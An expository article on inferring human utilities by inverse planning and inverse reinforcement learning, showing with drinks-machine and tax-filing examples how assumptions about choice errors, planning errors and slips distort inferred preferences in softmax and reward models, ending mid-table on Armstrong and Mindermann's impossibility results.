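# Inferring human utilities by inverse planning: when noise is mistaken for preference

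## Inferring what people value from what they do

Inverse planning is a method for working out what an agent wants from what the agent does. An observer starts with a model of how the agent turns goals into actions, then asks which goals would have made the observed actions likely. Cognitive scientists use the method to explain how people read one another's intentions. Machine-learning researchers call the same task inverse reinforcement learning and use it to give robots or programs goals that are hard to write down. Economists use their own version to estimate what consumers value. In all three fields, the model has to include some account of how people make mistakes, and a wrong account changes the goals the observer infers.

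Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, introduce the problem with a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may still be heading for the same place, but by an erratic path. She may have changed her destination. Or she may have finished an errand that the onlooker missed, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next goal. All three explanations fit the same movements but attribute different goals to her.

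### Bayes' rule and the softmax choice rule

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, turns the onlooker's guess into a calculation. Let "utilities" stand for the numbers that record how much a person values each outcome. Then

P(utilities | actions) ∝ P(actions | utilities) × P(utilities)

The left side is the probability of a set of utilities once the observer has seen the actions. The last factor, the prior, is what the observer believed beforehand, for instance that more people like cookies than like aubergine. The likelihood is the probability that a person with those utilities would act in this way. To calculate it, the observer needs a theory of how people plan, how far ahead they look and how often they make mistakes, so every conclusion about the person's values depends on that theory.

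Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that move the person between states, and rewards or costs for those moves. A state includes everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. A plan, or policy, specifies what to do in each state. In a maze, the state is the walker's position among the walls and the actions are single steps. If each step has a small cost until the walker arrives, the best plan is to take the shortest path. Golf, another of Baker and colleagues' examples, adds chance. The state includes the ball's position, an action is a choice of club and type of shot, each stroke has a cost of 1, and difficult shots have less certain results. Because a well-chosen shot can still go wrong, a ball in the lake doesn't prove that the golfer wanted it there or chose badly.

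The most common theory of behaviour is the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

For two options, the probability of taking the better one is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between their utilities. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person takes the better option. With a gap of 2, the person takes it 88% of the time if β = 1, 99.8% if β = 3, and 50% if β = 0. When actions have later consequences, the formula uses each action's expected value, which includes those consequences, in place of its utility.

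Suppose a woman takes the bus instead of the train. Beforehand, the observer thought it equally likely that she values the bus 2 units more than the train or the train 2 units more than the bus. How much her choice changes this belief depends on how reliable the observer assumes she is. If the observer assumes β = 1, the probability that she prefers the bus rises from 50% to 88%. At β = 0.5 it rises only to 73%, and at β = 0 it stays at 50%.

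Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for the softmax rule. They imagine a person who settles for choices whose average reward is within some margin of the best possible. Of all the patterns of choice that meet this condition, the softmax rule is the most random, so it assumes the least beyond the condition itself. A wider margin gives a lower β. The derivation does not show whether people's real mistakes are this random.

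### Where the method came from

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Sixteen volunteers watched an animation of a dot, described to them as an alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused along the way so that they could rate how likely each goal was. The simplest inverse planning model gave the alien one fixed goal, which left noise as the only explanation for a detour, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82. A model in which the alien could change its goal along the way reached 0.97. Because the fixed-goal model could not represent a change of goal, it fitted best when the alien's movements were assumed to be much noisier, with a β of 0.5 compared with 2.0 for the other model.

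A crude rule that used only the dot's latest movement scored 0.96 on the same task, because all the models' predictions agreed on most trials. In a second experiment, which distinguished the models better, sixteen people saw the whole path before judging what the alien had in mind at earlier points. The fixed-goal model's score fell to 0.57, while the latest-movement rule scored 0.91 and the changing-goal model 0.95.

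Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, studied choices instead of movements. They asked 85 students to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. The items were candies for about half the students and electric shocks to different parts of the body for the rest, where a choice showed what the chooser could tolerate. Choosing a single candy X over a bag of four other candies is strong evidence of liking X, but choosing a bag of four that includes X over a single other candy is weak evidence, because almost anyone would do it.

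Jern and colleagues made their predictions by applying Bayes' rule to the softmax rule. In a simplified example, each of three candies is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, and the observer starts with a 40% belief that any given candy is worth 2. When the chooser takes candy X, the observer's belief that X is worth 2 rises to 56%. Across the 47 choices, with no parameters fitted to the data, the full model's rankings correlated with the students' average rankings at 0.98 for candies and at 0.90 to 0.93 for shocks, depending on how the model compared one choice with another. For shocks, however, a rule that used a single surface feature of the choice did better than the model for 21 of 39 students.

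In their second experiment, participants judged which of two people liked X more. One had chosen X over C and E. The other had chosen X together with A over the pairs B with C and D with E. Two principles from earlier psychologists conflict here. One points to the first person, who chose fewer things, and the other to the second, who gave up more. Participants judged that the first person liked X more, as the model predicted. In a third experiment, 30 people compared pairs of choices that would be equally informative if choosers always took the best option. For example, seeing such a chooser repeat a choice would reveal nothing new, but participants treated the repetition as further evidence. Ordinary observers already seem to allow for some unreliability in the people they watch.

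Both studies measure agreement between a model and human observers. The aliens and the choosers were fictitious, so they had no real preferences to check the inferences against. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore evidence about how people judge each other's preferences, but it doesn't show how often they are right.

In machine learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as recovering a reward function from behaviour that the observer assumes is optimal. Their version therefore did not allow for mistakes. They found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and proposed choosing one under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Ramachandran and Amir later added a prior and computed a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing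 one. By then the machine-learning method closely resembled the psychologists', and *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian inverse planning as the same idea, named differently in the two disciplines.

Economists worked on this problem earlier. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace that work to papers by Daniel McFadden in 1973 and Rust in 1987. Economists do this to predict how people would respond to a policy nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its past offers little evidence of how people would respond to a lower tax. Researchers estimated what Danish drivers value, simulated other tax rates, and found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on fuel could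 leave most citizens better off while increasing revenue and cutting emissions.

Rawat and Rust show that the economics and machine-learning literatures arrive at the same softmax probabilities. The two fields interpret these probabilities differently. In the economists' model, the person always takes the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer sees just part of what the person sees. A commuter who takes the slow road on Tuesday has a reason, perhaps a parcel to collect. In much of the machine-learning work, the same choice counts as a lapse. The formula is consistent with both interpretations. The difference may hardly matter to someone estimating the effects of a tax, but it matters a great deal to someone designing a system that is supposed to correct the commuter's lapses and respect the commuter's reasons.

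### Why designers want utilities and not only imitation

A designer who wants a machine to behave just as people do can avoid most of this by using imitation learning, which trains a system on pairs of situations and actions without assuming the actions were good. But Armstrong and Mindermann list several reasons to infer a reward function instead, including to outperform people and to apply what the system has learned in new settings. When a bridge closes, a system that has only learned to turn left at it is stuck, but one that has learned that the driver wants to reach the hospital quickly can plan another route. In the largest published application of this approach that Rawat and Rust know of, engineers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

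Matching an expert is easier than surpassing one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a system can perform nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, even if it never recovers the expert's reward function. In the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person yields only a perfect mimic. Doing better requires a model of the person's errors, which he calls "the main affair." For example, a program that copies an amateur's chess exactly also copies the blunders. To play the game the amateur was trying to play, it has to know which moves were blunders.

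Christiano allows that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that one is good enough for designing a city or running a company, and he suspects that writing down how people depart from their goals is about as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Accurate prediction helps little here, because a model can predict every action correctly without identifying which ones the person would want to keep.

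### The same rule in pairwise comparisons

Many AI systems learn their goals without anyone demonstrating anything. People look at two outputs and pick the better one, and developers train a reward model, a program that scores outputs, to agree with the picks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with video clips one or two seconds long, showing simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed that

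P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

and adjusted the scores until the formula matched the raters' choices as closely as possible. This is the softmax rule with two options and β set to 1. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model, and it works much like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the odds of a win. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the canonical way to build a reward model for a language model, with each preference a noisy reflection of an underlying score.

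The 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues already needed a second kind of error, an assumed 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Raters misclick and lose concentration however obvious the answer is, but under the plain formula, mistakes almost disappear when one clip is far better. At a gap of 10, a rater would pick the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. The 10% assumption raises that to about one in twenty, so the fitting procedure can attribute a stray answer to inattention. Otherwise, a single stray answer would pull the two clips' scores together, because the formula makes such an answer nearly impossible unless the clips are close in value. The scores therefore depend on a judgement about how often people answer at random.

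Jeon and colleagues extend the rule to physical corrections and shutdowns. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside has chosen that push over other possible pushes, and someone who switches the robot off has chosen to stop it rather than let it continue. Given the options and a way to translate each into robot behaviour, the same formula covers demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this formula, including β. Rating data has additional defects of its own, but the basic inference is the same whether the evidence is a path through a maze or a click on the better of two answers.

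### Taste or error

Random mistakes do limited harm because they average out over enough observations, but mistakes that recur in the same direction don't average out. Under the softmax rule with any β above zero, people are always more likely to choose the better option. An observer using this rule will therefore infer that someone who repeatedly faces the same two options prefers whichever one they usually choose. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated poor choices distort the inference for this reason, and Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman name some common causes: false beliefs, poor planning, and a pull towards immediate rewards that makes people act against their earlier intentions.

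Sometimes the problem shows up as a poor fit to behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention whose behaviour a standard method could not capture, even when it could adjust the rewards, β, a rate of random choice and the weight on the future. In other cases, a false set of utilities fits well, so the fit does not reveal the error. The errors also vary in kind, because a person can go wrong in choosing a goal, planning for it or carrying out the plan. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) already uses separate softmax rules for choosing a strategy and executing it.

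When a person departs from the best course of action, the cause may be preference or error. A man who files his tax return late every year and pays the fine may dislike forms more than fines, in which case an assistant that nags him each spring is a nuisance. Or he may intend to file on time every year but misjudge how long it will take, in which case he would want the nagging. His record is identical either way, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

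## Deciding where errors enter: choosing, planning or carrying out

A man who files his tax return late may have made one of several kinds of mistake. He may decide each spring that the forms can wait another week, and regret it when the fine arrives. He may leave the job until the last evening and discover that he needs a statement his bank takes five days to send. Or he may finish in good time but click "save" instead of "submit." An observer who wants to allow for his mistakes has to decide which kinds to model, and how often each occurs, before inferring what he values.

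### The chain from utilities to actions

A model can represent behaviour as a chain in which any link can fail. A person's utilities lead to a goal, the goal to a plan, the plan to an intended action for the present situation, and the intention to what the person actually does.

A woman who prefers tea presses "coffee" on a drinks machine where the two buttons are next to each other. She may have made a choice error, wavering and then settling on coffee although she would have enjoyed tea more. She may have made a planning error, in which she wanted tea but misread which label went with which button, so she pressed the button she meant to press and got the wrong drink. Or she may have made an execution error, or slip, by reaching for "tea" and hitting "coffee."

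A helpful machine would give her tea in all these cases, but the errors follow different patterns over time. The more she cares about the drink, the less she will waver. If she has misread the labels, she will get the wrong drink every time until she notices. How often she hits the wrong button by accident depends mostly on the size of the buttons and the steadiness of her hand.

The observer sees only the press. To calculate its likelihood, the observer adds up every route by which a person with given utilities could have arrived at it:

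P(action | utilities) = Σ P(goal | utilities) × P(plan | goal) × P(action | plan)

The sum runs over every goal the person might have had and every plan that might have served it. Choice errors belong in P(goal | utilities), planning errors in P(plan | goal) and slips in P(action | plan). If a designer leaves an error out of its proper term, the calculation will attribute its effects to another kind of error or to what the person wants.

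*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the unseen steps with Bob, who wants breakfast. He could go to the café near his house, go to a coffee shop out of his way, or cook at home, which may mean buying coffee and milk at the grocery store, in either order. The paper's model lists every sequence of steps that would satisfy a desire, gives each sequence a probability, and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that match what the person did.

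This sum can favour one desire over another even when both fit the observed actions. In one test case, a figure on a map visits location A and then location C. Someone who wants to visit both places in any order is equally likely to start with C, so that desire gives the observed route a probability of about a half. A desire to visit A before C gives the route a probability close to 1, because no other order would satisfy it. The model favoured the ordered desire, and so did the 33 people who rated the possible explanations. When the figure took the same route on a second day, both the model and the raters favoured the ordered desire more strongly.

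Across 19 such cases, the model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a simpler version that checked only whether the actions satisfied the desire. This supports summing over unseen intentions. But Velez-Ginorio and colleagues built their cases from efficient routes and removed those that no sensible traveller would take, so the experiment gives no evidence about how to model mistakes.

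### Rewards, costs and the naive utility calculus

The chain needs a rule for how people get from utilities to goals. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose a simple rule that people use from early childhood to interpret each other. People assume that others pursue the plan with the highest utility, and do nothing if every plan has negative utility. A plan's utility is the reward of its outcome minus the cost of carrying it out.

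Because rewards usually come from outcomes and costs from actions, the rule separates what a person wants from what it takes to get it. Suppose the tea button is at knee height and the woman at the machine has a bad back. Tea is worth 5 to her and coffee 4, but bending down has a cost of 2. Tea then has a utility of 3 and coffee 4, so she correctly presses "coffee" even though she likes tea more. An observer who ignored the cost would conclude that she prefers coffee or that she pressed the wrong button.

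Young children make this kind of inference. In an experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were nearer. The children recognised that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each food once. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked both equally. With the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one, both puppets took the cookies. When the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

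The calculus also covers one source of choice errors, because people act on the rewards they expect, and their expectations can be wrong. In one study, four-year-olds saw two puppets choose the same unfamiliar fruit over another. One puppet tasted the fruit and said "yuck," and the children could tell that this was the puppet that had never seen the fruits before. An observer who allows for ignorance can explain such a choice without assuming that the chooser likes the taste or chooses at random.

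An action reveals more about what a person wants when it takes more effort. Climbing to the top shelf for an orange is much better evidence of wanting one than taking an orange that happens to be the nearest fruit. Refusing to help, however, reveals more when the request is easy, because it suggests that the person places little value on helping. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suspect that people read too much into failures to help when help would have been easy. A friend who never turned up to carry boxes may have wanted to come but planned the day badly. An observer whose model leaves out planning errors can explain the absence only by lowering the estimate of how much the friend cares or raising the estimate of how hard it would have been to come.

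Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present the calculus as a theory of how people understand behaviour, noting that utility theory fails to predict what people do in many economic settings. They restrict it to intentional behaviour, excluding habits, reflexes and accidents, so their formal model has a single noise term. The probability of a plan is proportional to exp(utility ÷ κ), which is the softmax rule with κ in place of 1/β. They justify the noise by saying that people estimate utilities imprecisely, so two plans of similar value are hard to tell apart. Since a plan includes both where to go and how to get there, κ covers both choice errors and planning errors. The model also includes a probability that a given plan will produce the observed actions, which could account for slips, but they don't specify a rate for slips.

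Related models put the noise elsewhere. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues apply the softmax rule to the choice among intentions and assume that people then carry out the chosen one as efficiently as they can. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, apply it to single steps. Their observer sees a pile of cookie crumbs in a room and infers which door someone came in by and where the person was going. The model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the judgements of 40 participants. The noise in this model has little to do with mistakes, because Lopez-Brau and colleagues set it low enough to make wasteful routes very improbable and used it to spread probability across routes of equal length. They also assumed that every step goes in the intended direction, and told participants that the people in the rooms walked directly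 to their goals. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, give slips a probability of their own, alongside mistaken goals and plans.

### What one press of "coffee" reveals

Suppose the machine again has both buttons at the same height. Before the woman presses anything, the observer thinks it 80% likely that she prefers tea and 20% likely that she prefers coffee, with a utility gap of 2 in either case. With β = 1, she settles on her preferred drink 88% of the time. She then presses "coffee."

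Suppose first that the model contains choice errors but no slips. Someone who prefers coffee presses "coffee" with probability 0.881, and someone who prefers tea does so with probability 0.119. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.2 × 0.881 = 0.176 for coffee and 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095 for tea. The probability that she prefers coffee is therefore 0.176 ÷ (0.176 + 0.095), or 65%.

Now suppose that people hit the wrong button 20% of the time. Someone who prefers coffee presses "coffee" either by choosing it and hitting the right button or by choosing tea and hitting the wrong one, which gives 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119, or about 0.73. For someone who prefers tea, the same calculation gives about 0.27. The probability that she prefers coffee now reaches only 40%. The calculation adds up four possible histories:

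| She prefers | She decided on | Her finger | Probability after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | slipped onto "coffee" | 39% |
| Coffee | Coffee | hit "coffee" as intended | 39% |
| Tea | Coffee | hit "coffee" as intended | 21% |
| Coffee | Tea | slipped onto "coffee" | 1% |

If a machine stored her favourite drink after this one press, it would store coffee if its designer ignored slips and tea if the designer allowed for them. If she presses "coffee" again the next day, the probability that she prefers coffee rises to 64% in the model with slips, so two presses count for about as much as one did in the model without slips.

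Where errors enter matters even more when an action takes several steps. Suppose the tea and coffee machines are at opposite ends of a corridor, and the woman starts in the middle and walks five steps towards the coffee. If errors enter only when she chooses, she made one decision and then carried it out, so five steps reveal no more than one, and the probability that she prefers coffee is again 65%. If errors enter only at each step, a tea drinker would have to make five errors in a row. Each step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the trip, one out and one back. If every step lowers utility by 1, the two directions differ in utility by 2, so each step is as informative as the whole choice was in the other model. After five steps, the probability that she prefers coffee is above 99.9%. A designer who assumes that errors enter only at single steps will therefore take nearly any sustained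 mistake, such as setting off for the wrong machine, as proof of what the person wants.

### Strong preferences that look weak

A single press is weak evidence under any model. More presses reduce the influence of the prior, but if the model leaves out slips, even thousands of presses will give the wrong answer about how strongly the woman prefers tea.

Softmax errors become rarer as the stakes rise: with β = 1, the 12% error rate at a gap of 2 falls to 0.25% at a gap of 6. Slips at a constant rate carry on regardless. Suppose the woman prefers tea by a gap of 6 and hits the wrong button 20% of the time. She ends up with tea in about 80% of cases. A model that contains only softmax errors has to find the gap that would produce this figure, and the answer is about 1.4. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

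| True gap | Share of presses on the preferred drink, with 20% slips | Gap inferred by a softmax-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 73% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 79% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 12 | 80% | 1.4 |

However much she cares, the inferred gap can't exceed 1.4, the natural logarithm of 80 ÷ 20. Rarer slips raise this limit but don't remove it. The limit is 2.9 at a slip rate of 5% and 4.6 at a rate of 1%.

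The ceiling does the most harm when a system has to make trade-offs. One customer mildly prefers tea to coffee, by a gap of 2. Another is allergic to the milk in the coffee, and for him the gap is 12. The softmax-only model infers gaps of 1.0 and 1.4, as if the two customers cared almost equally. Suppose the machine runs out of tea, and waiting for more lowers the customer's utility by 2. The wait is obviously worthwhile for the allergic customer, but a machine relying on the inferred gap of 1.4 would serve him coffee.

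Lowering β doesn't solve the problem. A β of about 0.5 would correctly give 73% of presses for a gap of 2, but for a gap of 6 it would give tea 95% of the time, when the real figure is 80%. Matching the 80% takes a β of about 0.23, which is too low for the gap of 2. Baker and colleagues' fixed-goal model had a similar difficulty because it could represent changes of goal only as a lower β.

A constant slip rate may also be unrealistic, since people may take more care when more is at stake. The allergic man probably looks twice before he presses. But if his care reduces his slips from 20% to 1% and no further, the inferred gap still cannot exceed 4.6.

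Christiano and colleagues assume that raters sometimes answer at random, which keeps their reward model from hitting the same ceiling. Without that assumption, if raters picked the worse clip one time in twenty, the inferred difference in score between two clips would not rise above 2.9, even if one clip showed a robot running and the other showed it lying on its back.

### Slips that land in the same place

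With two buttons, a slip can only land on the other button. Suppose there is a third button, for hot chocolate, well away from the other two. The woman values tea at 6, chocolate at 2 and coffee at 0. When she tries to press "tea," she hits "coffee" 20% of the time, but she never misses when she aims for either of the other buttons. Over many visits she gets tea 78% of the time, coffee 20% and chocolate 2%.

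A softmax-only model fitted to this record estimates that she prefers coffee to chocolate by 2.4, but she actually prefers chocolate by 2. When the tea runs out, the machine will offer her coffee, the drink she likes least, and a longer record will increase the model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

If the same slips fell evenly on the other two buttons, she would get chocolate about 12% of the time and coffee about 10%. The softmax-only model would then rank the drinks correctly, but it would shrink the gap between chocolate and coffee from 2 to 0.14. The reversal happens because all her slips land on one neighbouring button, so the model overestimates how much she likes that drink.

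To get the order of the woman's preferences right, a designer therefore needs to know which buttons are next to each other, as well as how often people slip. Suppose the designer assumes the right rate, 20%, but spreads the slips evenly over the other buttons, as Alanqary and colleagues do in their model. The best fit to her record then attributes only about half of her coffee presses to slips and the rest to deliberate choice, and coffee still ranks above chocolate.

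Planning errors can make a model infer the reverse of a person's true preference. If the woman in the two-button example prefers tea by a gap of 2 but has misread the labels, she decides on tea 88% of the time, and each time she does, she carefully presses "coffee." A softmax-only model then infers that she prefers coffee by a gap of 2. Allowing for slips makes the error worse. If the model assumes that 20% of presses hit the wrong button, even someone who always wanted coffee would press it only 80% of the time. The woman presses it 88% of the time, so the model infers the strongest preference for coffee that its prior allows.

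### Allowing for too many slips

A designer who has seen these failures may assume that people slip often, but the model may then treat real preferences as slips. Suppose the woman does prefer coffee, and the observer starts with the same 80% belief that she prefers tea. If the observer assumes that she hits the wrong button 40% of the time, her first press of "coffee" raises the probability that she prefers it from 20% to only 27%. She has to press it four times in a row before the observer thinks she is more likely to prefer coffee than tea. At an assumed slip rate of 50%, no number of presses would change the observer's belief.

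A model that assumes too high a slip rate can also miss a real preference while fitting the data perfectly. An office worker might drink tea from Monday to Thursday and coffee on Fridays, and never press the wrong button. He presses "coffee" 20% of the time, so a model that assumes 20% slips and ignores the day of the week can explain all his choices by supposing that he always wants tea. A machine that used this model to correct his slips would give him tea on Fridays too. That correction would be welcome to the woman who prefers tea by a gap of 6 and often misses the button, and her totals are almost the same as his.

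A model that assumes too high a slip rate exaggerates people's preferences. Someone who prefers tea by a utility gap of 1 and never slips chooses it 73% of the time. A model that assumes 20% slips attributes part of the other 27% to slips, and infers a gap of 2.

A single rate for everyone is unlikely to suit both the office worker and the woman. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, in *Beyond rationality*, suggest that ordinary observers don't use one. They hypothesize that, because emotions and personal quirks affect how people move, observers judge how efficiently someone moves against a baseline for that person. To find each customer's baseline at the drinks machine, an observer would have to watch them when it was already clear which drink they were trying to get.

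## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A longer record of what someone does makes many estimates more precise, but it can't distinguish between two accounts of the person that predict the same behaviour. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. A designer can work out which quantities are identifiable before collecting any data, and will need an assumption or another kind of evidence for the rest. Choices alone don't reveal how strongly people feel, and we can infer what people want from their choices only if we assume something about how they plan.

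### Strong preferences and steady choosers

In the softmax rule, utilities appear only multiplied by β. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves every choice probability the same, so choices determine the product but not the separate values. A woman who takes tea 73% of the time may prefer it by a utility gap of 2 and choose erratically (β = 0.5), or prefer it by a gap of only 0.5 and choose more consistently (β = 2).

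A wrong β often does no harm when we infer one person's utilities. It scales them all by the same factor, which doesn't change their order, their relative sizes or which option is best for her. This holds only if her β is the same for all her choices. If she picks drinks half asleep and lunches wide awake, a model with a single β will exaggerate how much she cares about lunch relative to drinks.

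Mistaking noise for preference does harm when a system compares people. Suppose two colleagues each prefer one drink to another by a utility gap of 2, but one has β = 0.5 and the other has β = 2. They choose their preferred drinks 73% and 98% of the time, respectively. A model that assumes β = 1 for both infers gaps of 1 and 4. If the system then adds up their utilities, it gives the steadier colleague's preference four times the weight of the other's.

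That can change a decision. Suppose an office can stock only one drink. Three erratic people prefer tea by 2 each, and one steady person prefers coffee by 2, so tea is better by 4 in total. The model estimates a total preference of 3 for tea and 4 for coffee, so the office stocks coffee. More data would only reduce the uncertainty around these estimates. People who choose while tired or hurried would count for less in such a system, although they care just as much.

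Theory doesn't determine the value of β. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the softmax rule from conditions on consistent choice, but the derivation leaves β free. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right level of randomness is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, measured how much assuming the wrong noise level distorts inferred payoffs. They simulated pairs of players in random competitive games and tried to recover the payoffs from 10,000 observed plays. Their noise parameter, called temperature, corresponds to 1/β, and its true value was 2. The true payoff parameters formed a vector of length 1. A standard method missed this vector by an average of 0.14 when given the true temperature, 0.50 when the temperature was set to 1, and 1.04 when it was set to 4. Errors of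 about this size are expected, because halving the assumed temperature halves every inferred payoff and doubling it doubles them.

Virk and colleagues then estimated the payoffs and the temperature together, with an error of only 0.12. They had to assume that the payoff vector had length 1, a normalisation that sets the scale by convention rather than from the data. When they assumed a wrong length, the method still recovered the relative importance of the payoffs, but its temperature estimate was wrong by the same factor as the length.

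A designer could normalise people's utilities in the same way, for instance by setting the gap between each person's best and worst drink to 1. The two colleagues would then count equally, as they should. But a customer who mildly prefers tea would also count the same as one who is allergic to the milk in the coffee. The designer can't tell from choices alone whether the normalisation has removed a difference in steadiness or a difference in need.

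### Groups, timing and fixed standards

The problem is smaller if everyone is judging the same thing. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates scores for a set of items along with the reliability of each worker who compares them. It assumes all workers share one set of scores. If one worker picks the better of two items 98% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, the first has four times the β of the second. Only the common scale remains undetermined, and a normalisation can fix it harmlessly.

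The assumption of shared scores is reasonable for questions with right answers, but not for taste in drinks. The method allows β to be negative for workers who tend to pick the worse item. In an office of tea drinkers with one coffee drinker, it would treat the coffee drinker as someone who likes tea but keeps choosing against it. Flipping the sign of every score and every β leaves their products unchanged, so the comparisons fit equally well if everyone but the coffee drinker is choosing badly.

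Pooling anonymous choices can also make a group's average preference appear reversed, even if everyone has β = 1. Suppose seven people in ten prefer tea by 1 unit of utility and the other three prefer coffee by 6. On average the group prefers coffee by 1.1. But the tea drinkers choose tea 73% of the time and the coffee drinkers almost never do, so 51% of the group's choices are for tea. Fitting a softmax model to the pooled choices would give a very slight preference for tea.

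*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that the average preference in such a pool cannot be identified from choices alone, but can be if the designer also records how long each choice took. The result relies on the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a boundary. The evidence drifts faster when the preference is stronger, and a more cautious person sets the boundary further away. In the simplest version, the choice probabilities depend only on drift multiplied by boundary, which is the scale ambiguity again. Response times separate the two. If two people both take tea 73% of the time, but one has four times the drift and a quarter of the boundary, that person decides sixteen times as fast. For an anonymous pool, however, the proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary,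 and the paper warns that caution may vary between people and over time.

Another remedy is to ask about options one at a time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response from a language model as having an average reward and its own amount of noise. Comparisons between responses cannot determine the overall level of reward or the joint scale of reward and noise. Two extra questions, each about whether a single response meets a fixed standard, determine both. The distance between the two standards serves as the unit of measurement, so the method depends on different raters meaning the same thing by "good enough."

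### Beliefs and the value of the next step

Even if the designer knows the scale, behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, because people also act on beliefs. A walker who avoids a corridor may dislike it or think it is a dead end. Rawat and Rust describe the problem as having more unknowns than observed probabilities. With five places and three possible actions in each, behaviour supplies ten independent probabilities, two per place, because the three in each place must add up to 1. The designer has to find fifteen rewards, as well as anything the person believes about where the actions lead.

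Economists usually assume that people's beliefs are correct and fix one reward in each place, which leaves ten unknowns for ten numbers. Researchers can instead take the reward as known and estimate the beliefs. For example, a tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so researchers can use the player's serves to estimate what the player believes.

Rawat and Rust also show that a reward can predict behaviour perfectly and still differ from the true one. The false reward credits each action with the value of the place it leads to, minus the value of the place the person is leaving. Under such an estimate, a driver might appear to enjoy turning left at the bridge, when the driver only wants to reach the hospital beyond it. Both accounts predict the same driving on the old roads, but if the bridge closes, the estimated reward still favours the turn.

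### Any reward fits any behaviour

So far the observer has known at least the form of the error model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the later version of their paper on impossibility, consider an observer who does not. They describe a person as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair fits the behaviour π if p(R) = π. They also assume that the observer already knows π completely, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so the result does not depend on a shortage of data.

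Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the behaviour meets the requirement. For example, if a man files his tax return late every year, an observer could say that he cares only about growing vegetables and that his planner makes him file late whatever he cares about. This account is absurd, but it correctly predicts that he will file late every year.

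A system with no information about the reward can't rule out large regret by acting cautiously. Regret is the difference between the best achievable value and the value the system achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose a machine must serve tea or coffee, one of which is worth 1 to the customer and the other −1. Serving the wrong drink gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever drink is right, and no other strategy guarantees less.

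These results are proved, but they allow absurd planners. We would usually exclude such hypotheses with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it fails here. They support this by constructing three simple but useless pairs, which they call degenerate, and one pair that reverses the person's true preferences. The table applies all four to the late filer, assuming that he wants to file on time but misjudges how long it will take.

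| Planner and reward | What he supposedly wants | How he supposedly acts | What an assistant with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | He files late regardless of what he wants | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner, reward of 1 for whatever he does | To do exactly what he does | Perfectly | File late, as he does |
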